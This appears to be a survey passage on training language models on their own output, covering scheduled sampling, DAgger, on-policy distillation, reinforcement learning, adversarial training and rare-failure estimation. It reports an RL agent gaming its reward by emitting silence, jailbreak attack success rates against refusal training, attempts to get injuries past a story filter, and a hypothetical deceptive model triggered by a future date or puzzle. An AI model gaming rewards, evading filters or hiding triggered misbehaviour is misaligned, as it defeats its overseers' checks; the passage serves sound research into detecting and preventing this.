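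Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the problem is worst in new situations. Pretraining keeps KL(people ‖ predictor) small, and the penalty during RL keeps KL(agent ‖ predictor) small. But KL(agent ‖ people) can still be large, and it is infinite if the agent sometimes does something people never do.

Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses Solomonoff's preference for short programs to predict how people act. For any program that imitates people, there is another that does the same until some event E happens and then pursues the reward. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Until E happens, both programs fit the data equally well, so no amount of data changes this ratio. Once E happens, the agent can switch to pursuing the reward while adding at most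 about Δ bits of KL divergence from the imitator.

When we only want predictions, we can ignore a contrived exception that takes 20 bits to describe because it is so improbable, as in the earlier simplicity argument. But an agent that gains from the exception can adopt it with a total KL divergence from the predictor of only about 14 nats, however long the exception continues. More training data helps only by including simple events that had not occurred before, and Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to occur grows extremely slowly.

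They also trained an agent based on Mixtral, an open base model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward when the student sounded more positive. They limited the agent's KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

The agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher's line was empty, the student's tended to be empty too, and the scoring model rated an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the predictor gave further silences a higher probability. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing so that more replies would fit. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

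It is hard to say how much of this exploits a prediction error. After several empty lines, a good predictor should predict another, just as it should predict more mistakes in careless homework. But it may have overestimated the chance of the silence starting. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 such conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence, though they didn't count any. They also acknowledge that no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and that their agent was too weak to test the whole theory. The experiment still shows that a small total budget can permanently change a long conversation. They propose an imitator that asks for help when its plausible hypotheses make different predictions, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

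### Prompts that nobody would write

Hardly anyone will type the garbled question about soil by accident. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find behaviour too rare to come up in practice, and can miss other behaviour if it searches the wrong kind of prompt or gets stuck. A prompt found this way therefore barely helps estimate how often ordinary users will see an error.

A prompt's frequency in web text stops being a good measure of its importance once people or software select prompts for their effects. People share prompts that worked for them, and developers use software to tune prompts to a benchmark. Batorski and colleagues needed only about a hundred candidate prompts per search, all in readable English. Deliberate searches have also found prompts that get past safety training, though models from separate pretraining runs have partly different weaknesses. During reinforcement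 learning, a model's own replies can create an unusual context, even when the user does nothing unusual.

Some of what searches reveal also happens on ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues removed tokens from the original Wikipedia passages as long as the model's continuation stayed exactly the same. On average, they could remove 61% of the tokens. Many of these were modifiers that a reader wouldn't miss, but what remained was often closer to a telegram or an unstructured list than to a sentence.

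## Training a predictor on its own output

Developers can train a model to continue its own text by putting tokens it generated into the training prefixes. But log loss requires a target token at every position. In a corpus, the target is the token that actually followed the prefix, while a prefix the model has just generated has no such token. Training methods that use a model's own output therefore need another way to choose the target.

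### Keeping the original text's next token

The cheapest option is to leave the target unchanged. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed this method, which works through each training text one token at a time:

1. Compute the log loss of the model's prediction on the original text's next token.
2. With probability ε, add that original token to the prefix. Otherwise, add a token sampled from the model's prediction.
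3. Move to the next position and continue from the new prefix.

ε starts near 1, because an untrained model's samples are almost random, and falls during training. Bengio and colleagues tested the method on captions for photographs, using a score (BLEU-4) that measures overlap with captions written by people.

| Tokens in the training prefixes | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the original | 28.8 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 |
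| Scheduled sampling, with random words as replacements | 29.2 |
| Always the model's own | 11.2 |

Scheduled sampling contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning contest. Replacing input words with random ones also helped a little, so training on the model's own mistakes may not explain the whole gain.

But the original token may make no sense after the new prefix. Suppose the text is "She lives in New York" and the model writes "Paris" in place of "New". The target is still "York", so training makes "Paris York" more probable.

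Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, proved that this problem doesn't go away with more data. He considered texts of two tokens, x₁ and x₂. With P as the true distribution and Q as the model's, scheduled sampling minimises

KL(P₁ ‖ Q₁) + ε · E_{z∼P₁}[KL(P(x₂|z) ‖ Q(x₂|z))] + (1 − ε) · E_{z∼Q₁}[KL(P₂ ‖ Q(x₂|z))]

Here P₁ and P₂ are the overall frequencies of tokens in the first and second positions, and z is the first token that the model sees. When ε is 1, the last term is zero, which leaves ordinary training. In the last term, the model samples z independently of the original first token, so z carries no information about which text the target came from, and the best prediction is P₂ for every z.

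Suppose the corpus contains only two documents, AA and BB, and they are equally common. With ε at 0, the model always writes the first token itself. Whichever token it writes, the original document is equally likely to be AA or BB, so the target for the second token is equally likely to be A or B. The model therefore minimizes its loss by giving each token a probability of 50%. Half of what it writes is then AB or BA, neither of which is in the corpus.

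Values of ε between 0 and 1 reduce the error but don't eliminate it. If the model has learned that A and B are equally common in the first position, the best probability for a second A after an A is ε + (1 − ε)/2. When ε is one half, that probability is 75%, so a quarter of the documents the model generates are still impossible.

Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling did well on captions because training stopped before reaching this optimum. The photograph may also have helped, since it limits which words fit at each position. If the input fully determines the output, the original token remains correct after any mistake. In the copying task described earlier, for example, the prompt's single bit determines every later bit, so scheduled sampling would penalise a model for copying its own mistakes. Most web text has no input that determines what comes next.

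### Asking an expert

Ross and colleagues avoid targets that don't fit the prefix by asking an expert about the situations that the learner actually reaches. Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), repeats a simple loop:

1. Train a policy to imitate recordings of the expert.
2. Run the policy and record every situation it gets into, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
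4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

After N rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best on validation data. The earlier worst-case bound grew with the square of the number of steps T. For DAgger, with enough rounds and unlimited data in each,

learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + u·T·e_N + O(1)

Here u is again the maximum cost of repairing one mistake, and e_N is the lowest average error of any single available policy over all the situations collected. Suppose that T is 1,000, the error rate is one in 10,000 and u is 5. The quadratic bound on the extra cost is then 100, while DAgger's is 0.5 plus a constant.

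The two error rates come from different situations, so a real comparison would be less straightforward. The proof also assumes that the number of rounds is roughly proportional to u·T and that the loss is strongly convex, which isn't true for neural networks. If one mistake ruins everything that follows, u is close to T and the bound is no better than before.

An expert who knows the hidden facts can also prevent the prize-and-frog delusion. Suppose the model chooses box 1 at random and, before it opens the box, someone asks the expert where the prize is. The expert will say box 1 only half the time, so training on these answers teaches the model that its own choice isn't evidence of the prize's location.

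Ross and colleagues could consult an expert, which was a person for a racing game and a near-optimal planning program for Super Mario Bros. For web text, the expert would have to be whoever wrote the page. If a model has written three paragraphs of a blog post and made a mistake in the second, developers can't ask the bloggers it learned from to continue the post, and those bloggers might never have written those paragraphs anyway. Developers can pay other people to continue it, but the model then learns to predict what those people would write, and they would probably correct the mistake. Each continuation is also only one sample from the distribution that a predictor should learn, and every round of training produces new prefixes to label.

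A stronger model can take the expert's place when the task has a clear goal. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), a student model and a teacher model took turns within each attempt at a software task, and the student then trained on the teacher's answers. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, a student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% and one with 8 billion solved 29.8%. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those from the best alternative training method.

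But a teacher model makes mistakes too. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticizes DAgger for treating the teacher as always correct, and argues that many of an agent's actions can be judged right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the task ends.

### A stronger model as the teacher

On-policy distillation gets more information from the teacher than a single answer. The student writes a text, and the teacher computes a distribution over the next token after each of the student's prefixes. With p_T for the teacher and q for the student, the objective of Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, is to minimise

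L = E_x E_{y∼q(·|x)} [ (1/|y|) Σ_n KL(p_T(·|x, y_{<n}) ‖ q(·|x, y_{<n})) ]

Each update holds the sampled text y fixed and changes only the student's predictions along it. Agarwal and colleagues started with students that could already write adequate answers, so that the teacher's feedback on those answers would be useful. Their method's gains over the starting students were 2.1 times those of standard distillation on fixed texts for summarisation, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic.

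The formula uses forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities. Many later versions use reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p_T), which averages over the student's. Both are zero when the student matches the teacher, but they favour different compromises when it can't. Suppose the teacher gives two good tokens 49% each and a bad one 2%, and the student can produce only one of these two distributions:

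| Student's probabilities (good, good, bad) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 96%, 2%, 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favours covering both good tokens, even though the bad one then gets 33% of the probability. Reverse KL favours choosing one good token and giving the other almost no probability. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes students' output less varied and gives unstable feedback where the teacher is uncertain.

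Huszár argued in 2015 that reverse KL suits a model meant to write plausible text. But minimizing it requires the true probability of whatever the model writes, which a corpus can't provide. A teacher model's probabilities can stand in for the true ones, but the optimum is then the teacher's distribution, including its errors.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives an example of this feedback. A student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher, which could answer the question correctly, gave low probability to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the text before it. The teacher is also a predictor, so after a mistake, the target it gives the student may be the text that usually follows such a mistake.

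### When the teacher is unreliable

Several 2026 studies measured how useful a teacher's predictions are on a student's text. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B part of a weaker model's attempt at a maths problem and let it finish.

| Share of the student's attempt in the prompt | Teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 29% |
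| 90% | 22% |

The student's own accuracy was 12%, so the teacher's lead shrank from 48 points to 10. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the teacher on equally long prefixes of its own, so length may account for part of the fall. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with another pair of models and found that the teacher was still much more confident on its own text than on the student's. Letting students write longer answers during training helped up to about 9,000 tokens, but at 39,000 their results got worse.

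Teachers can also assign high probability to text that has plainly gone wrong. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) shows a student stuck repeating itself while the teacher rates the repeated tokens as likely. This may be good prediction, since text that has repeated itself many times often continues to do so, but it doesn't train the student to stop.

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 904 maths problems chosen because it solved them at most three-quarters of the time. The teacher was Qwen3-4B. The student's predictions moved closer to the teacher's during training, but its accuracy fell in all eight configurations the researchers counted (p = 0.008). In a control experiment, the same software raised a weaker student's accuracy on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%.

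The evidence for harm is weaker than the eight-out-of-eight result suggests. One of those configurations imitated reference solutions and another used a reward for correct answers, so neither tests a teacher's feedback on a student's mistakes. The main test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The control also changed both the models and the problems. The results still show that a student can match its teacher more closely on prefixes the student wrote without getting better at the task.

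Researchers have proposed several fixes. Zhang and colleagues retrain the teacher first, rewarding it for reaching the right answer from a student's unfinished attempt. This raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 22% to 48% when it continued from the first 90% of an attempt, but lowered its accuracy on problems it started from scratch by 6.6 percentage points. Students still learned more from the retrained teacher.

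Liu and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged and steer the student towards text that the teacher can handle. Where the student is unsure, they compare its most probable next tokens and reward those that would make the teacher more confident about what comes next. The teacher's confidence can be misleading, though, because it can also be high when the text is stuck in a repetitive loop.

Fu and colleagues compare the two models on the teacher's most probable tokens instead of only on the token that the student wrote. In *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) use reverse KL mainly on tokens to which the teacher and student assign similar probabilities. On other tokens they switch to forward KL, which moves the student towards alternatives that are more probable under the teacher.

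Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the most direct answer to what should follow a mistake, in *Backtracking When It Strays*. When the teacher assigns too low a probability to the student's reasoning, they find the step where the reasoning went wrong and have the teacher continue from just before it. They then train the student on its own faulty attempt, followed by a transition and the teacher's correction. The student learns to go back, and the teacher never has to continue from the faulty text.

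| Repair | Gain over comparison methods |
|---|---|
| Retrain the teacher on student prefixes (Zhang and colleagues) | 3.8, 3.0 and 0.8 points in three pairs of models |
| Reward tokens that keep the teacher confident (Liu and colleagues) | 2.6 points on average; 4.9 on one maths test with very long answers |
| Compare the teacher's top tokens (Fu and colleagues) | 5.3 points on maths; 6.9 when training also included another task |
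| Use reverse KL only where the teacher seems reliable (Xing and colleagues) | 3.3 points on maths, 4.0 on code, 5.1 on instructions, 6.2 on science and technology |
| Return to a point before the mistake (Wang and colleagues) | About 3% on average |

These gains come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. Some also have simpler causes. In Fu and colleagues' maths experiment, just ignoring special tokens that the two models split differently gave 4.3 of the 5.3 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with other random seeds, and they caution against relying on the 0.8-point gain.

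Developers may not always need the student's prefixes. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, by Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), reports that a method that trains only on text the teacher wrote beat the on-policy methods tested, at about a tenth of the training cost. The method mixes two targets, the teacher's full distribution and a single token sampled from it. The single token teaches the student to commit to one choice where a wrong symbol would ruin the answer, such as a plus sign in a calculation, while the full distribution preserves variety elsewhere.

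### Scoring the whole output

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a correct next token at all. The model writes a complete output y in response to a prompt x, a person or program gives it a score r, and training follows the gradient

∇J = E_{y∼q}[ r(x, y) · Σ_t ∇ log q(y_t | x, y_{<t}) ]

Training makes every token in a high-scoring output more probable, including those written after a mistake. Developers usually subtract the average score of several attempts at the same prompt from each attempt's score, so that attempts scoring below average become less probable.

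Training a model on its own output makes it possible to reward recovery from errors. In the copying task, a score that counts correct bits in the model's own output would clearly favour copying the first bit over copying the last, which log loss on correct strings can't do. Zhang and colleagues' retrained teacher is better evidence from real models, since it learned to finish other models' flawed attempts when trained only on a score for the final answer.

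Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, combined such scores with a teacher's feedback to repair models whose weights they had compressed to below three bits each. After ordinary distillation, 70% of one small model's answers to a set of maths problems ended in repetition. Training the model on its own output cut this to 17%, close to the uncompressed model's 12%, and raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%. Because they used both kinds of feedback, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scores.

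A single score gives little information about a long answer. If the total is wrong, the score doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the problem or made an arithmetic mistake. Thinking Machines Lab quotes results from the Qwen team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a maths competition from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of GPU time. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours, although that comparison leaves out the compute used to create the teacher. If every attempt fails, there may be nothing to reinforce. Chen and colleagues had to distil their compressed models before using reinforcement learning because the models initially produced nothing worth rewarding.

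Reinforcement learning also changes the model's training objective. In the AA and BB example, suppose each real document scores 1 and everything else scores 0. A model that always writes AA then scores as well as one that writes each document half the time, so the true distribution is only one of many optima. If BB scores 0.9 instead, the only optimum is to write AA every time. A KL penalty toward the original predictor can reduce this shift. If that predictor is accurate and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the best policy writes AA 73% of the time, compared with 50% in the true distribution.

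For many users this is an improvement. After a page of careless sums, a good predictor predicts more mistakes, while a model rewarded for correct answers should get the next sum right. This may be part of why earlier errors didn't affect thinking models in the running-sum experiment. But it doesn't make the model an ideal predictor of unfamiliar text. As noted earlier, models tuned on human preferences predict web pages worse than their base models do.

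The change of goal comes from the reward, not the algorithm. Thinking Machines Lab runs on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning software. The reward for each token is log p_T − log q, where p_T is the teacher's probability for that token and q is the student's, so the optimum is the teacher's distribution. If the true distribution p replaced p_T, the same procedure would train an accurate predictor on prefixes it wrote itself. But for web text, nobody can compute p for whatever the model writes.

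### Where each method gets its target

| Method | Source of the target | Does the true distribution remain the optimum? | Prefixes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sampling | The original text's next token | No, unless the input settles the output | Original text mixed with the model's tokens |
| DAgger | An expert's answer | Yes, if the text's real source answers and training uses log loss | Those the learner reaches |
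| On-policy distillation | A stronger model's next-token distribution | Only if the teacher predicts correctly there | Those the student writes |
| Reinforcement learning | A score for the whole output, with no target for each token | Not in general | Those the model writes while seeking a high score |

The prefixes in the last column all begin with prompts that developers chose. Training a model on its own attempts at maths problems gives it practice with its own mathematical mistakes, but the training may never include a news page dated 2060 or a garbled string that someone found by searching. The model's behaviour on such prompts still depends on how its training generalises.

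## Training on found failures, and asking where models disagree

A developer can add prompts on which a model fails to the training data, along with the right answers. Prompts with a total probability of 10⁻¹² have almost no influence on ordinary pretraining, but if they make up 1% of a new training set, their weight in the gradient rises by a factor of ten billion. However, someone has to find the prompts first and know the right answers.

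### Find a failure, label it, train on it

Adversarial training turns this into a loop:

1. Search for inputs that the model handles badly.
2. Have people or a program label them.
3. Train on them along with the earlier data.
4. Search again, this time against the new model.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, applied the loop to a filter for a story-writing model. The filter was a classifier with 304 million parameters that was meant to reject any sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. They first trained it on about 166,000 labelled excerpts based on fan fiction. Contractors then wrote injuries that would get past it, GPT-3 paraphrased their examples, and contractors wrote more with a tool that suggested replacement words. These attacks produced about 19,000 labelled examples, which replaced some ordinary excerpts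 so that the training set stayed the same size.

| Test | Before the attacks | After training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary story excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

A test on ordinary excerpts would have shown no improvement at all, although failures had become twice as hard to find. (The filter missed so few injuries partly because its threshold was very strict. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts.)

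The time it takes to find a failure depends on who is searching. Against the final filter, contractors mostly found borderline cases, such as a passage that only implied a character's father had died. The researchers, using other tactics, could still get descriptions of direct injuries past it. Examples that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on earlier filters, so the remaining failures were mostly old weaknesses that the loop hadn't reached.

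### The rule or the instance

If a developer trains a model to continue one page dated 2060 with a forecast, the model might learn to forecast for any future date, or only for pages much like that one. To find out which, the developer has to test it on a different kind of prompt that was kept out of training, because a test on the same page would give the same result either way.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, ran tests that come close to this on chat models that should refuse harmful requests. A common form of adversarial training shifts the vectors that represent a prompt's tokens in whatever direction does most to produce the harmful answer, and then trains the model to refuse anyway:

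minimise over θ: E_x [ max over δ of loss(x + δ; θ) ]

Here x is the prompt, δ the shift and θ the model's parameters. The inner maximum covers the neighbourhood of each training prompt, and the outer average covers only the training prompts. A harmful request written in the past tense may lie outside all of those neighbourhoods.

To find such prompts, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They gave it the start of a harmful answer and had it write prompts that might have come before that answer. The table shows how many of 100 harmful behaviours each attack obtained from Llama 3 8B.

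| Training | Strings from gradient-guided search | Diffusion model's prompts | At least one of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 98 | 100 |
| Shifted vectors | 4 | 88 | 88 |
| Shifted vectors and searched strings | 4 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion model's prompts | 20 | 23 | 88 |
| Diffusion model's prompts and shifted vectors | 8 | 32 | 36 |

Training on shifted vectors also helped the model resist searched strings, which it had not trained on, so it learned more than the specific examples it was given. This training barely helped against fluent rephrasings. Training only on the diffusion model's prompts had the opposite weakness, since an attack that tries many random alterations of a request still obtained 88 of the 100 behaviours.

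The combined method does best, but its training included prompts from the same diffusion model that generated the strongest attack. The harmful behaviours used in training and testing came from different benchmarks, so the result shows generalisation to new requests, but it is weaker evidence of generalisation to new kinds of attack. All the methods that use shifted vectors also made the model less willing to help with harmless requests, lowering its compliance score on a test of such requests from 66% to about 46%.

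The choice of which failures to train on mattered a great deal. The model resisted 78% of the diffusion attacks after training on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour, but only 39% after training on the 16 least effective. That was worse than training on a single effective prompt, which gave 46%.

A model that passes every such test may still have learned only a narrow behavior. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks safe in ordinary evaluations, so adversarial training can fail to test whether the model would recover after starting an unsafe answer.

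Refusal is also an unusually easy label, because the same sort of reply is acceptable after every attack, whereas a predictor needs a different next-token distribution for each prompt. A developer can supply the answer to "347 × 28" in a strange layout, but for a garbled string about soil, somebody first has to decide what counts as a good prediction.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

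When a search finds nothing, the failure may be absent or just very rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the failure's probability from the network's structure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all strong at once, and each is strong on one prompt in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are strong is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. We can calculate this without finding a prompt that triggers them all. The result depends heavily on independence, because if the 20 features were always strong together, the probability would be 1 in 100.

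Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a particular token t would be the model's top prediction M(x) when the prompt x comes from a given distribution D:

q_t = Pr_{x∼D}[M(x) = t]

Two of their four methods still search for triggering prompts, and then correct for having searched. They sample from another distribution G that favours promising prompts, and weight each success by the prompt's probability under D divided by its probability under G:

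q_t = E_{x∼G}[ (D(x)/G(x)) · 1{M(x) = t} ]

The last factor is 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose D picks each token uniformly from 1,000 possibilities, and the model outputs t only when three positions hold three particular tokens. The true probability is 10⁻⁹. If G gives each of those tokens a 50% chance in its position, one sample in eight makes the model output t, with a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. The average over all samples is 10⁻⁹, and a few hundred samples are enough for a good estimate. But if the search never finds the three tokens, the estimate is zero.

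The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary prompts. One fits a normal distribution to the margin between the score of t and the highest score of any other token. If the margin averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, t gets the highest score only when the margin is at least six standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. If the margin had an exponential upper tail instead, the probability would be nearly one in a thousand. The other method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into a part that favours t and a remainder, then recombines the parts from different prompts. This gives 100 million combinations from 10,000 prompts, but assumes that the two parts are independent.

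Wu and Hilton found that the search methods did better than extrapolation, and that both did better than plain sampling. But they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark and introduced a method that breaks one rare event into stages. If one activation in eight passes each of ten stages, the estimate is 8⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁹.

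When overestimates and underestimates were penalized similarly, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because it tends to overestimate. The reference values are themselves rough for the rarest tokens, because they come from about 4.3 billion samples, in which a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear about four times.

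### Why the inputs need an exact distribution

The search methods need D(x) to compute their weights, but nobody can compute the probability of every prompt that users will send. The estimated probability of an output also changes with D. If a popular template happened to put the three trigger tokens in place, and one user in a thousand adopted it, an output with an estimated probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear a million times as often as estimated.

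*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If D contains only prompts from earlier years, an estimate of zero for the probability of misbehaviour is correct but gives no warning of the later failure. The Alignment Research Center raises a harder case, in which a deceptive system misbehaves only when given the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that testers cannot solve. It also concedes that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, and hopes for estimates good enough to expose deliberate misbehaviour.

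Some recent work avoids the problem by fixing the prompt, which someone still has to choose, and estimating how often the model's random sampling leads to a harmful reply. All the probabilities then come from the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues sample from deliberately unsafe versions of the model and reweight the results (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model, but sample more from unfinished replies whose internal activations suggest that the rare event is near (*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026).

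These estimates also don't show that an output is wrong. Wu and Hilton estimate the probability that a model ranks a particular token first. This is easy to check, but the token may be a good prediction. To estimate the probability of an error, a developer needs a program that recognises errors. The developer could then train the model to lower that estimated probability, which would extend adversarial training to failures that no search had found.

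### Asking only where plausible models disagree

A learner can also wait until it meets an unfamiliar situation and then ask for the answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that does this while it copies a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job:

1. It keeps a large collection of models of the demonstrator, each weighted by its starting weight and by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far.
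2. It ranks them by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model counts as plausible if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose two models are plausible when the imitator reaches a page dated 2060. One gives a short story 90% and a forecast 10%, and the other gives the story 20% and the forecast 80%. The imitator writes the story with probability 20% and the forecast with probability 10%, and asks in the remaining 70% of cases. On an ordinary page, where the two models agree, it hardly ever asks.

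DAgger queries an expert about every situation the learner reaches and assumes the learner can start over many times. This imitator queries the demonstrator only when its models disagree, and it never needs a restart. It also updates its weights only on actions the demonstrator chose, so it avoids the prize-and-frog delusion, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence.

### The guarantee and its price

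Because the imitator gives each action the minimum probability assigned by any plausible model, its probability for an action can never exceed the demonstrator's if the true model of the demonstrator is among them. A rival model might copy the demonstrator perfectly until some event and then start predicting harmful actions, but it can only cause the imitator to ask a question, not to do anything that the true model rules out. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* therefore presents the method as a limit on what a learned optimiser with the wrong goal could accomplish.

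Questions slightly weaken this limit. If the imitator asks with probability θ, an action can be up to 1 + θ times as probable as under the demonstrator alone, because the demonstrator's answers add to the imitator's own choices. These factors multiply over time, so the guarantee also requires questions to become rare. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that

E[ Σ_t θ_t³ ] ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the true model's starting weight. A finite sum means that θ_t must tend towards zero, although the total number of questions may still be infinite. The true model stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. When it does, and the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, an event that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. That last bound shrinks very slowly,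 only with a power of the logarithm of the event's original probability.

One experiment tested the method on an imaginary travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considered 3¹², or 531,441, models of the agent's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. About 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation, and it asked on about 4% of them. If all the models began with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The proof shows that questions die away, but the limit is too large to show that the method is practical, so evidence for that has to come from experiments like this one.

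The true agent was one of the 531,441 models, but no list of programs is likely to contain an exact model of a real person. If every plausible model shares an error, they agree and the imitator doesn't request help. This is a serious concern for language models, because separate pretraining runs in the seed experiments failed on many of the same prompts. Developers also have to set α well below w without knowing w.

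The other obstacle is computation, since running ten language models takes about ten times as much as running one and provides only ten hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda cite robotics-style experiments by Menda and colleagues in which a learner was more robust if it deferred to its demonstrator when a small ensemble disagreed. The theorem doesn't cover an ensemble that lacks the true hypothesis, but such an ensemble can still reveal errors that its members don't share.

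### What someone has to supply

| Method | What pretraining text doesn't supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Prompts that cause failures, with a correct answer to each | Failures of a kind that no search found |
| Estimating rare outputs | An exact distribution over inputs, and a test for the unwanted output | Failures on inputs that the distribution leaves out |
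| Asking on disagreement | Hypotheses that include the truth, and someone to ask | Errors that all the plausible hypotheses share |

For adversarial training to help with the page dated 2060, a developer must think of trying future dates and decide that a forecast is the right response. Someone could then estimate how often the model writes fiction after such dates, after specifying which future-dated pages to count. An imitator that asks a demonstrator when its models disagree doesn't need anyone to foresee the problem, but the demonstrator would have to know what to write, and nobody knows what the news will be in 2060. The user can still say whether they want a forecast or a story, and that may be enough for the model to use a skill it already has.
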